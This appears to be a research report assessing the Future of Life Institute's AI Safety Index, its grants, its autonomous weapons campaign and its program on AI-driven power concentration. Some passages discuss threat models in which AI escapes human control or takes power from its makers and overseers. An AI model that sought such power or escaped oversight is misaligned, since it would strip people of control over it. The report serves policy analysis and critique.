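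FLI's attack on Anthropic is evidence against the suspicion that Tallinn's investment in the company makes FLI less critical of it. The attack also shows that FLI's target has shifted to self-improvement. The 2023 letter concerned the power of new models, and Aguirre's caps concern computing, which inspectors could measure. Self-improvement is harder to define. Programmers at every AI company use AI to write code, and FLI has not explained how much of this a regulator should allow.

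### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

FLI also puts pressure on companies by grading them. The fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, from Summer 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). "Existential safety" means readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

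FLI's staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence, partly through a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then grade each company in the domains they know best, and decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves. FLI averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domains. FLI reported these results in July:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
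|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

On this grading scale, an A is worth 4.0. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for existential safety, but ranked them above the others for their research and their support of outside researchers. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds.

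Anthropic came first in the index in July, but FLI's leaders condemned it in November. The index mostly rewards good practice, such as publishing policies and testing models before release, and existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, so a company can lead the table while doing what FLI most wants to stop. The last column is the most relevant one for readers who share FLI's main worry.

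Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern FLI itself: whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, these would make up about 3% of the overall grade, too little to change the overall results. But the second measures agreement with a campaign, and a company could have good safety practices and still oppose a ban.

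Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the reviewers, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share FLI's concerns about advanced AI. FLI says that it chose people without conflicts of interest. Russell, however, received an FLI grant in 2015 and directs a research centre that FLI has supported. These ties give him no obvious reason to favour one AI company over another, but calling him "independent" slightly overstates his distance from FLI.

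Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download. It told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models prevent a few companies from deciding what is safe for everyone. The objection is fair for one indicator, whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, because that is very hard to do once the weights are public. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral failed in those domains too.

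Other companies have said less about their grades. After the previous edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep working on safety as its models improved, and xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, 2025).

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. That may be true, and the index gives employees who want better policies something to cite. But xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, and the leading companies weakened their pledges to pause while FLI was grading them.

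### Grants for safety research

FLI began making grants against loss of control before it campaigned for a pause. In July 2021, soon after Buterin's gift, it announced a $25 million program to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The program focused mainly on AI and began with fellowships for young researchers.

The fellowships, named after Buterin, support technical research on preventing an AI catastrophe. FLI offered to cover tuition and fees for PhD students in the United States, Britain and Canada, along with a stipend of $40,000 a year and $10,000 for costs such as travel and computing. Postdoctoral researchers could get $80,000 a year and up to $10,000 for research costs, but they needed a mentor at the institution where they planned to work. Applicants for either fellowship could come from any country.

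The fellowships fixed a weakness of the 2015 grants, many of which Open Philanthropy had thought too small to pay for one graduate student. A fellowship also commits a young researcher to the subject for years, which makes it harder for an established laboratory to relabel its existing work.

FLI has also supported research organizations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs at Berkeley, studies how to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction. CARMA, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, works on assessing and managing the risks of advanced AI. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI brings researchers together and, according to FLI, held its first conference in Paris in 2025.

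### Do the grants serve the campaign?

These grants pay people to make advanced AI controllable, while FLI campaigns to stop companies from building some of it. The two aims are compatible in principle, because the prohibition proposed in the October 2025 statement would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence could be safe, and they can hardly agree on that without research. Brakel likewise asked for limits on self-improvement until the research is done.

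Safety research can also speed up the race. Paul Christiano, who had an FLI grant in 2015 for other work, later helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings. He wanted to make AI follow human wishes, but the same method made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people. A system that does what its users ask is both safer and more profitable. Some of FLI's fellows may also join the companies it wants to restrain, where they could make products safer and improve those companies' reputations.

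Aguirre argues in his essay that people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors. If so, improving today's methods will never satisfy the statement's first condition. Some of the index's reviewers also doubt those methods. One criticised companies for relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". On this view, much ordinary safety research is useful for the AI tools that FLI would allow, but cannot make superintelligence safe.

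Other research would fit the campaign better. Aguirre favours formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system has some property, such as an off-switch that always works. He also wants secure chips that would let countries check whether others were respecting a limit on computing. Research on such chips would help even if nobody ever learned to control superintelligence, because enforcing a prohibition requires a way to detect violations.

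A PhD takes about five years, so a student who started in 2022 would finish around 2027. If Tallinn was right that safety research would not be ready in time, the fellowships will do the most good if the campaign first gives the researchers more time.

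## How important are autonomous weapons in FLI's campaigns and its spending?

FLI was campaigning against autonomous weapons eight years before it asked AI companies to pause. As part of the campaign, it produced its best-known film and sent staff to the United Nations. But FLI has made very few grants in this area, and it has given the campaign less prominence in the last few years.

### The case against the weapons

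FLI's *An introduction to the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* presents a moral objection and a warning about security. The moral objection is that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Better engineering cannot remove this objection, because it applies even to a machine that picks its targets more carefully than a soldier would.

On security, FLI's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* warns that the harm someone can do with these weapons depends only on how many they have. An army with ten thousand rifles, by contrast, needs ten thousand people to fire them. FLI therefore regards autonomous weapons as potential weapons of mass destruction. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so terrorists could probably get them once factories were producing them cheaply.

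FLI also expects autonomous weapons to make wars start more easily and grow faster. FLI's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* points out that the expense and deaths of war have sometimes kept governments from fighting, and cheap machines would reduce both. If each side's weapons react to the other's within seconds, a mistake could become a battle before any officer understands what has happened.

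The argument about mass destruction is currently the weakest of these, because states already have much better ways to kill thousands of people, and nets, guns and jamming stop many small drones. The argument about spread is stronger, because armed groups already use cheap drones and new software is easy to copy.

People who worry mainly about superintelligence have another reason to support the campaign, because a weapons treaty would give hostile governments practice at limiting AI together before they had to limit more powerful systems.

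### Which weapons FLI would ban

FLI wants to ban only some military AI. On its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* page, it asks for a ban on weapons that target people, are highly unpredictable, or work "beyond meaningful human control". Like the Red Cross, it wants states to regulate the rest. *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) distinguished fully autonomous weapons from the many semi-autonomous ones already in use, which keep a communication link to a person who approves or makes decisions.

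Under such a treaty, an army could still use AI to move supplies or analyse images. A ship could probably keep an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, since the gun does not aim at people and behaves predictably. An AI could also recommend targets to an officer, even if the officer barely looked at them before approving them, unless the treaty defined "meaningful" strictly. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites "accidental school strikes" as evidence of the risks of military AI. The ban FLI proposes might not prevent a strike that an officer ordered because of a bad AI recommendation.

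A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a harder case. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that the drones were completely beyond their operators' control and that AI guided them towards fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. But a ban limited to weapons that target people would not have covered these drones, because they were aimed at canisters. FLI's other two categories might cover them, but those are vaguer, and governments would argue about what they include.

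### Objections and FLI's answers

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could spare civilians, because a machine does not panic, get tired or want revenge, and might eventually tell a soldier from a farmer more reliably than a frightened recruit can. In FLI's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark replied that current AI is "inherently unpredictable and fundamentally brittle". The Zaporizhzhia drone fits that description, although human pilots also miss their targets. He added that weapons that worked well would still escalate conflicts and spread to terrorists, so FLI's case does not depend on the weapons being inaccurate.

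Countries also want these weapons for defence. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and Jones acknowledged that a fully autonomous weapon would not have this weakness. An army that gave up autonomy could lose to one that kept it. FLI responds that a ban should be global, but each side would then need a way to check that the other was complying.

Verification is the most serious problem. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update might turn one into the other. FLI's 2015 letter pointed to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which many chemists and biologists had supported. These are mixed precedents, because inspectors can look for chemical stockpiles, but the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale. A determined government might also break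 a treaty on autonomous weapons without being caught. The treaty could still discourage companies from mass-producing the weapons and selling them openly, which would reduce the danger of terrorists getting them.

### From an open letter to the United Nations

AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the open letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. FLI had helped to organise it, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). In the copy circulated by Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of campaign groups, the letter ends by asking for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". An early count found 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. FLI's page now shows 34,378.

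The letter's main value was in who signed it. Diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots had been campaigning since 2013, before FLI existed. The letter showed them that thousands of people who build AI wanted a ban too. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* described it as "more Facebook post than rallying cry", and at 437 words it did leave out the hard questions, such as verification.

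*Slaughterbots* followed in November 2017. In the film, unknown attackers use tiny drones to murder politicians and student activists, and Russell then appears to say that there is still time to prevent this. Campaigners showed it at the UN talks in Geneva that month. It reached a huge audience, but no government is known to have changed its position because of it. The film may also have misled people about what autonomous weapons would be used for, since the drones at Zaporizhzhia were searching for fuel targets.

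In 2018 FLI asked people to sign its Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. Signatories agreed that nobody should ever let a machine decide to take a human life, and promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. FLI's page lists 5,218 signatories. DeepMind signed, but in 2025 its parent company, Google, dropped its own promise not to build AI for weapons. Employees could quote the pledge to their managers, but FLI could not enforce it.

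In September 2018 FLI accused Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia of slowing the UN talks and "obfuscating the process" (Future of Life Institute, 2018). FLI then became more involved in the diplomacy. *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022*, which FLI submitted to the UN, describes a consultation on AI and peace that FLI hosted in September 2020. The consultation called for more involvement from private companies and for states to "move beyond guiding principles". FLI also addressed a conference at the Austrian foreign minister's invitation, and took part in the UN expert meetings of 2021 and the review conference that December.

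FLI released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, a sequel to its earlier film, shortly before the 2021 conference and used it to call for a treaty. Delegates agreed only to continue discussions.

Support for binding rules has grown a great deal since then. FLI, the Red Cross, Austria and the groups in Stop Killer Robots can all claim some credit, but nobody can separate their contributions.

### The UN talks in 2026

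The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In early September 2026 an expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible treaty. Later that month FLI cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Anna Hehir, FLI's Head of Military AI Governance, said there that states had "already agreed by consensus to a draft text", which was a generous description of elements for a possible treaty. Løvold works for Lex International, which also wants a treaty, but his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) called the expert group's report "heavily watered-down".

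In October, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). A coalition of 50 states soon called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules, and the US largely preferred to let each state set its own controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

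Halfway through the review conference in November, supporters of a binding agreement numbered 98, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold's account shows how little that majority counted for:

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
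| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The final text runs until 2028 and does not commit anyone to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called it a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Tegmark called it "an empty agreement" in FLI's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). He urged states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", presumably the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations.

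In the 1990s, governments frustrated with the CCW wrote their own treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Most countries joined and the trade in mines shrank, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Those three would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too, and their absence would matter more because they are among the leaders in military AI.

The failure in Geneva is also discouraging for FLI's campaign against superintelligence, which needs agreement from the same powers. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" for weapons already in use. However, a government that expects to lose control of superintelligence has a selfish reason to accept limits on it, whereas autonomous weapons are useful to the armies that have them.

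### Do weapons still feature among FLI's main projects?

FLI also spoke about military AI earlier in 2026. In February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) explains that Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Tegmark praised the company for defending the principle that AI should never kill without meaningful human control, and asked lawmakers to write both limits into law. He made Anthropic's position sound closer to FLI's than it was. Anthropic objected that current AI is too unreliable for these weapons, but accepted that they might one day be critical for national defence.

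FLI made the dispute the main story of its newsletter, *DoW vs. Anthropic*. In September it released a podcast episode with Katrina Manson, *Can Humans Still Control AI-Assisted Kill Chains?*

But autonomous weapons no longer appear to be among FLI's main projects. In March 2025 its home page still included "Educating about Lethal Autonomous Weapons" among twelve featured projects. By the autumn of 2026 the page's menu of recent projects listed an assembly, a declaration and an advertising campaign, all on keeping AI "pro-human", and the AI Safety Index. A menu of four recent projects leaves out a lot, so the absence of weapons is only weak evidence that FLI now gives them less priority.

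FLI also posts less often on its separate *Autonomous Weapons Systems* website, whose archive has posts from eleven months of 2021 but from only five months since. Some of this work has moved to a monthly newsletter, a weapons database and a guide for diplomats. These mostly serve people who already follow the issue, whereas the films were meant for the general public.

The clearest sign is the list of four things FLI wanted every country to do about AI, which Aguirre published during the UN General Assembly in September, the day after the New York forum. None of them concerned weapons, even though FLI's introduction to his statement mentioned that the UN Secretary-General had just warned against killer robots.

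### Few grants for a long campaign

The clearest example of an FLI grant on autonomous weapons is still the $136,918 for Roff's study in 2015, six years before Buterin's gift. FLI says it has also paid for partner organisations to make films on the subject. None of the grant programs in its public archive has autonomous weapons in its name, and its topic page on them has only one item under "Grants".

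FLI's tax returns add little evidence about its spending on autonomous weapons. None of the five grants it itemised for 2022 was for work on weapons, but the donor-advised fund could have paid for such work without the payments appearing on FLI's return.

FLI has also supported the Federation of American Scientists for work on AI and global risk. This is probably the closest FLI has come to a grant on military AI since the 2021 gift. The work covers much more than autonomous weapons, so counting the whole grant as spending on them would overstate FLI's support. FLI's research grants on nuclear war are separate.

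FLI may make few grants for work on autonomous weapons because its own staff do the work. Two people on its staff list have military or national security titles. FLI spent $5.0 million on personnel in 2025, or about $130,000 for each of the 38 people on the mid-2026 list, so two average employees would cost roughly $260,000 a year. That annual cost is nearly twice Roff's grant, but only 1% of what FLI spent on grants in 2025. The estimate is rough because other staff help with the campaign and the national security job probably covers much else.

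Work on autonomous weapons also needs less research than AI safety does. FLI can pay scientists to look for a way to control a superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to do. Diplomats already know what a weapons treaty could contain, but Russia and the United States will not agree to one, and another study would be unlikely to change that.

This explains why FLI has funded little research, but not why it has funded so few campaigners. Treaty campaigns need money for travel, legal advice and local groups that can press their own governments. By early 2025 FLI was offering grants to groups that would involve the public in campaigning for safe AI, so it was willing to pay others to campaign. It also had enough money to run a similar grant program on autonomous weapons.

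A fall in priority is therefore only part of the explanation, because weapons received hardly any of the grant money in 2015 either, when they were plainly one of FLI's main causes. Musk's conditions limited FLI's choices then, but after 2021 it could choose freely, and it still treated weapons as a subject for its own staff. Since then, FLI has given weapons a smaller share of its public campaigning, and superintelligence has taken most of that space.

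## What does FLI mean by AI-enabled power concentration, and which projects did it fund?

FLI opened a grant program for power concentration in the summer of 2024, though its archive has none for autonomous weapons. In the call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, FLI wrote that power can mean owning a decisive share of the world's money, labour or materials, controlling what people read and watch, or having a firm hold on government. FLI notes that power in the past has usually involved some of each, and it fears that AI could give most of it to a few people.

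### Governments, companies or nobody

The call repeats the three outcomes from FLI's May 2024 position: governments that use AI for surveillance and control, companies more powerful than elected governments, and AI systems that hold power with no human in charge. FLI thinks domination by such a government or company would leave most people permanently "economically irrelevant and politically impotent".

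Emilia Javorsky, the physician who directs FLI's Futures program, discussed these fears in *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*, a 2024 episode of FLI's podcast. She said AI could give a single company control of labour. Employers have always needed workers, who can strike or quit, but a company with capable enough AI could replace them with chips. She also thought a company could run its own surveillance state that could extend across national borders.

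Javorsky said that none of this requires superintelligence, and that the AI of 2024 had already put society on this path. She blamed only the large general-purpose systems that a handful of companies were building. Specialised tools such as AlphaFold could have the opposite effect, because many companies could build them and compete. Aguirre also prefers specialised AI, but because people can control it.

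The interviewer asked Javorsky whether the companies were growing simply because people wanted their products. She replied that none of them had a viable business model yet, which is less convincing now that Anthropic has filed to go public. A better reply would be that people can like a product and still dislike what happens once everyone depends on it, as many users of social media do.

### Is losing control a kind of power concentration?

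FLI links an AI takeover to the other two outcomes by arguing that an AI able to run an economy for its owners could also run it without them. On this view, loss of control is a further stage of power concentration. For example, a company could replace its workers with AI, then its managers, and finally the executives who supervise the AI. Fewer people would hold power at each stage, until nobody did.

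On this argument, the same AI systems could cause both problems, and either would leave most people in much the same position. Someone whose labour nobody needs and whose vote changes nothing has little protection, whether a president, a company or an AI is in charge. Anyone who hopes to gain from concentrated power also might not keep what they gain.

But the remedies can conflict. Breaking up a dominant AI company would leave each successor with less power but put more companies in the race. Putting all advanced AI in one closely guarded laboratory might make it easier to control, but whoever ran the laboratory could dominate everyone else. Using one term for both dangers makes this conflict easy to miss.

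Aguirre argues that a superintelligence would take power from whoever built it. If he is right, a dictatorship that relied on one would not last, and a ban on building one would be the best protection against all three outcomes. But if a superintelligence's makers could keep it obedient, their rule might last for centuries, and research on making AI obedient would have helped them. In its campaign for a prohibition, FLI mostly assumes that control would fail, but in its call for proposals it takes the danger of obedient AI just as seriously.

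This broad definition also makes FLI's record harder to assess, because almost all of its AI work could count as opposing power concentration. In its 2024 position, FLI cites its lobbying for the EU's AI Act and its collaboration with the forecasting website Metaculus as examples. When judging grants, it is more useful to count only work that addresses people or organisations gaining power over others.

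### The call for proposals

FLI offered up to $4 million, $1 million less than it had mentioned that May. It expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000 for up to three years. Academics, nonprofits and civil society groups from any country could apply, and outside experts would review their proposals confidentially. For-profit companies could not apply, so the grants would not fund startups to compete with the large AI firms.

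The first round of reviews began on 30 July 2024. FLI's newsletter announcing the program, *New $4 million grants program!*, listed 15 September for the second round, but the program page now lists 31 October, so FLI probably extended the deadline. One of FLI's aims was to find out who was working on power concentration. Javorsky said the topic had been only a "side mention" in public discussion of AI risks.

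FLI told applicants that it might pay them directly or through "one of its donor advised funds". This supports the suspicion that FLI's tax returns leave out many of the projects it chooses. The wording also suggests that FLI has more than one such fund.

Among the topics FLI suggested were:

- "public AI", developed outside the usual corporate model and with more public control
- AI assistants that are loyal to their users
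- ways to decentralise the governance of AI without spreading dangerous systems
- the question of when open-source software has reduced concentration and when it has increased it
- sharing income in a world where human labour has lost its value
- new methods of finding out what the public wants
- legal action against abuses of power by AI companies

Javorsky was especially interested in loyal AI assistants. When a company's assistant recommends something, users can't easily tell whether the advice serves them or the company. She wanted independent developers to build assistants with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the user's interest as a lawyer must act in a client's.

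She also wanted projects that could grow. She thought people had already built plenty of prototypes for cooperation and decentralised decision-making, but had no marketing budget or sales team to spread them. FLI therefore invited proposals on how to turn small pilots into something many people use.

### What FLI did not want to fund

The call discouraged five kinds of proposal:

- those that dismiss the rapid growth of AI's abilities, the need for safety, or technical facts such as how easily users can remove a model's safeguards
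- those that only do more of what existing measures against concentration already do
- those that treat "democratization" as simply making AI widely available
- those likely to give power to AI systems instead of people, even if the systems are decentralised
- those that do not focus on AI as a cause of the problem or part of the solution

These rules exclude much ordinary anti-monopoly work. A standard monopoly case against Google, or a campaign for more staff at the US competition agencies, would be more of what already exists. Yet Javorsky named antitrust law, which governments use to block mergers and break up monopolies, as the first policy that could help. Existing law may well be the best tool, and it often fails for lack of money or political will. A funder could help with both.

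FLI had some reason to focus on new ideas, because $4 million would pay for little antitrust litigation and other funders support more general work. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave $367,500 to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, for research on the industry's concentrated power (*General support for research on diagnosing the harms*, 2025).

The requirement to take rapid AI progress seriously is harder to defend. Some of the sharpest critics of technology companies think that predictions of superhuman AI are mostly marketing. Even if they are wrong, they may have a good plan for limiting the companies' power. Javorsky herself recommended a paper on open AI by Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now. A scholar who proposed similar work could have failed to meet FLI's requirement by also arguing that AI is overhyped.

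On open-source AI, the call rules out the simplest proposals, such as paying a team to publish a powerful model for anyone to download, but allows work on safer ways to release models. FLI also says it would not favour handing decisions to a network of AI agents, however many people owned them, because power would still pass from people to machines, which FLI's wide definition of power concentration covers.

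### Thirteen awards

FLI posted the awards in July 2025. There were 13, and its program page summarises nine of them.

By far the largest known award, $1,661,750, went to OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software that lets others use data without getting a copy of it, according to FLI's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025). That is more than three times the most FLI had expected to give any project. AI companies often copy articles and research from the internet and train models on them without paying. OpenMined planned to build a small working version of an alternative, in which a newspaper, for example, would keep its archive on its own computers. An AI company would send a query, the newspaper's computers would process it, and the company would pay for the result. The newspaper could refuse any query.

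This would give data owners some bargaining power, but AI companies have already trained on much of the public internet and might see no reason to join. Charging for each query could also help the richest companies, because they could afford data that smaller rivals could not.

Two other awards were for technical work. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, planned to simulate social situations, such as online discussions before an election, and test defences against AI that manipulates people. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, planned to use its award to invite research proposals on safeguards that stay in place when someone retrains an open model.

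Such safeguards matter because open models help keep power from concentrating, but malicious users could cause catastrophes with powerful ones, according to a project overview on Manifund, a fundraising website for charitable projects. Researchers have found promising ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that retraining does not easily restore it. If these methods became reliable, a company could publish a model with much less fear that someone would use it to make a weapon. The methods would not help if the model escaped human control, since nobody could recall the copies.

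Two grants funded journalism. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists got $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain influence in politics, information and the military (FLI's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025). CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, got $350,000 (FLI's *CalMatters*, 2025). With its partner The Markup, it planned to investigate who controls AI development and to expand a public tool that tracks political donations and lobbying by AI companies.

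California is a good place for this work because many leading AI companies have their headquarters there and state politicians have tried to regulate them. But FLI lobbies on AI too, and readers would benefit from seeing how much both companies and advocacy groups spend. FLI later made a separate institutional grant of $487,000 to a British newsroom for reporting on AI, including the relationship between technology companies and governments. FLI says in *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) that it has no editorial control over that reporting. It does not say this in its notices for the Bulletin and CalMatters, although established newsrooms normally insist on independence.

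The Institute for Security and Technology got its award for legal work with the Institute for Law & AI. The two institutes planned to advise US agencies on how far to consider national security when enforcing antitrust law against AI companies. A company facing a break-up might argue that the United States needs large AI firms to stay ahead of China. Clear guidance could help officials reject that argument when it is weak, but companies could also use the guidance to argue more persuasively.

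Another project reviews laws and programs on AI-enabled mass surveillance, drawing on studies of terrorism and emergency powers. Governments often gain surveillance powers during a crisis and keep them afterwards, so this is a sensible place to look for weaknesses. The recipient may be the Peace Research and Education Program, which received $350,000 for a project led by Marine Ragnet, according to FLI's *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025).

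FLI gave the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative $157,565 for political science (FLI's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*, 2025). Keir Reid's team there planned an index of how much AI helps all kinds of governments, including established democracies, to concentrate power. The index could show whether this is getting worse in a country before its government cancels an election or closes a newspaper, but it would depend on information about surveillance that governments usually keep secret.

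Formation Research got $80,300, below FLI's expected range, according to FLI's *Formation Research* (2025). It studies "lock-in", in which a group's power becomes so secure that nobody can remove it for a very long time. It planned to forecast the probability of different kinds of lock-in, rank the threats, develop ways to prevent them and build a test of whether AI systems add to the risk. The forecasts will be hard to check because there are no past cases of AI lock-in to compare them with.

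Of the nine projects FLI summarises, five are mainly about companies and two are mainly about governments. The other two, on lock-in and manipulation, could apply to either. None is mainly about AI systems seizing power for themselves, so in practice FLI used the program to fund work on the narrower problem of some people dominating others.

None of these nine grants funds the design of public AI, a loyal assistant or a new way to share income, which were among FLI's bolder suggestions. FLI does work on sharing income through the Windfall Trust, and Javorsky argued that companies should commit to sharing before they become rich, because people rarely give up great power once they have it. FLI may not have received good proposals on the other two subjects, or the proposals may have needed more than its $500,000 limit. But it gave OpenMined $1.66 million, so it was evidently willing to exceed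 that limit for a project it liked.

### Did FLI spend more than $4 million?

The 13 awards probably total more than $4 million. The six whose amounts are known, to OpenMined, CalMatters, the Bulletin, the Peace Research and Education Program, the Cambridge initiative and Formation Research, total $2,915,590. The other seven would need to average only about $155,000 to bring the total above $4 million, and that is near the bottom of the range FLI had announced. If they were about as large as the known awards other than OpenMined's, the total would be roughly $4.7 million.

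One aggregator of grant data puts the total at $5.6 million. For that to be right, the other seven awards would have to average about $383,000, which is high but within FLI's range. The figures are amounts FLI recommended. It told applicants it would approve multi-year projects one year at a time, so it could pay less if a project went badly.

Before Buterin's gift, the closest FLI had come to funding this subject was two 2015 grants on jobs and the AI economy. OpenMined alone got more than eleven times as much as those two grants.

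### What the projects have produced

In late 2026 FLI's program page still described only what the projects planned to do. FLI requires a short report before each yearly payment, so it presumably knows more than it has posted there. The journalism should be easiest for outsiders to judge, since anyone can read the articles.

Two publications from 2025 show what some of the recipients were working on around the time of the awards, though neither clearly resulted from FLI's funding. Reid and eight co-authors published *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend et al., 2025) in May, six weeks before FLI posted his grant. The paper identifies four features that modern surveillance and censorship systems share: they take in huge amounts of data, reach conclusions by methods nobody can inspect, make decisions automatically and leave no human in a position to intervene.

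*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* distinguishes authorities that collect information about citizens from those that control the information citizens receive. It leaves out the concentration of power in private hands, but doesn't claim that this matters less. Reid's project for FLI also concerns governments, so the paper would be a natural foundation for the index.

In August 2025 researchers at Mila published a simulation of a social network. They connected Concordia, a framework for simulating everyday offline life, to a server running Mastodon, an open-source social network, so that the simulated people could also talk online. Researchers can use the simulation to test defences against manipulation without experimenting on real voters. How useful the results are will depend on whether the simulated people react to propaganda as real people do.

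The simulation closely matches what FLI agreed to fund, and the researchers published it less than a month after FLI posted the award, so they had probably begun without FLI's money. This recalls Open Philanthropy's worry about the 2015 grants. But a team that already has a working simulation is more likely to finish the next stage than one starting from nothing.

### Would safety rules protect the largest companies?

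FLI wants governments to license advanced AI and also wants competitive markets with many participants. Melanie Mitchell objects that licences and limits on open models could protect the leading companies, which suggests that these aims conflict. A large company can easily pay for lawyers and safety audits that would ruin a small one. Limits on open models could also deprive many startups of the free systems they build on.

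Mitchell suspected that this suited some companies. She told Bordelon that firms threatened by open-source AI benefit when they "portray open-source AI as being extremely dangerous". Buterin has raised a related worry about rules that leave only one favoured AI company.

Ben Cumming, responding for FLI, pointed to the technology industry's much larger campaign against regulation. Bordelon named Meta and IBM as companies using their resources to resist strict rules. But both supported open models at the time, so Mitchell would have expected them to object. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that critics said would gain, mainly sold access to closed models. A law can also help a large company even if nobody intended it to.

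FLI's stronger argument is that open source itself does little to give power to the general public, though it may make some companies less dependent on others. In its call for proposals, FLI points out that the big technology companies became enormously powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives. It adds that the benefits of openness often go to whoever already has the most resources.

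Javorsky gave three reasons in the podcast. Training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so most small organisations could never make one, however much code was free. A company that releases a model can also use the improvements outside developers make, which amounts to free research. Releasing a model openly also makes it harder to establish who is liable for the harm it causes.

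She thought Meta had a further motive. A company can gain by lowering the price of a product that people use with its own, as cheap petrol makes cars more attractive. Google gave away its Android operating system, which lowered the price of phones and put pressure on Apple. Meta earns money from Facebook and Instagram, so free AI could improve those services while hurting rivals that had to sell AI to survive. Javorsky used the term "power washing" for presenting open source as the solution to power concentration.

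She did not oppose open models in general. Academics need them, especially those who study AI safety and have to look inside a fairly advanced system. She thought developers should make models as open as they safely can, and should not build unsafe ones at all. She worried that competition from free releases could push every company to move faster and take less care.

These are good reasons to doubt that open source is enough, but Mitchell claimed only that restricting it would make concentration worse. The history of the technology industry doesn't settle that question, because the big companies might have become even more powerful without free alternatives. Javorsky was also speaking before DeepSeek, a Chinese company far smaller than Google, gave away models good enough to alarm its American competitors. Even if open models don't defeat the largest companies, they can limit what those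 companies charge and give customers an alternative.

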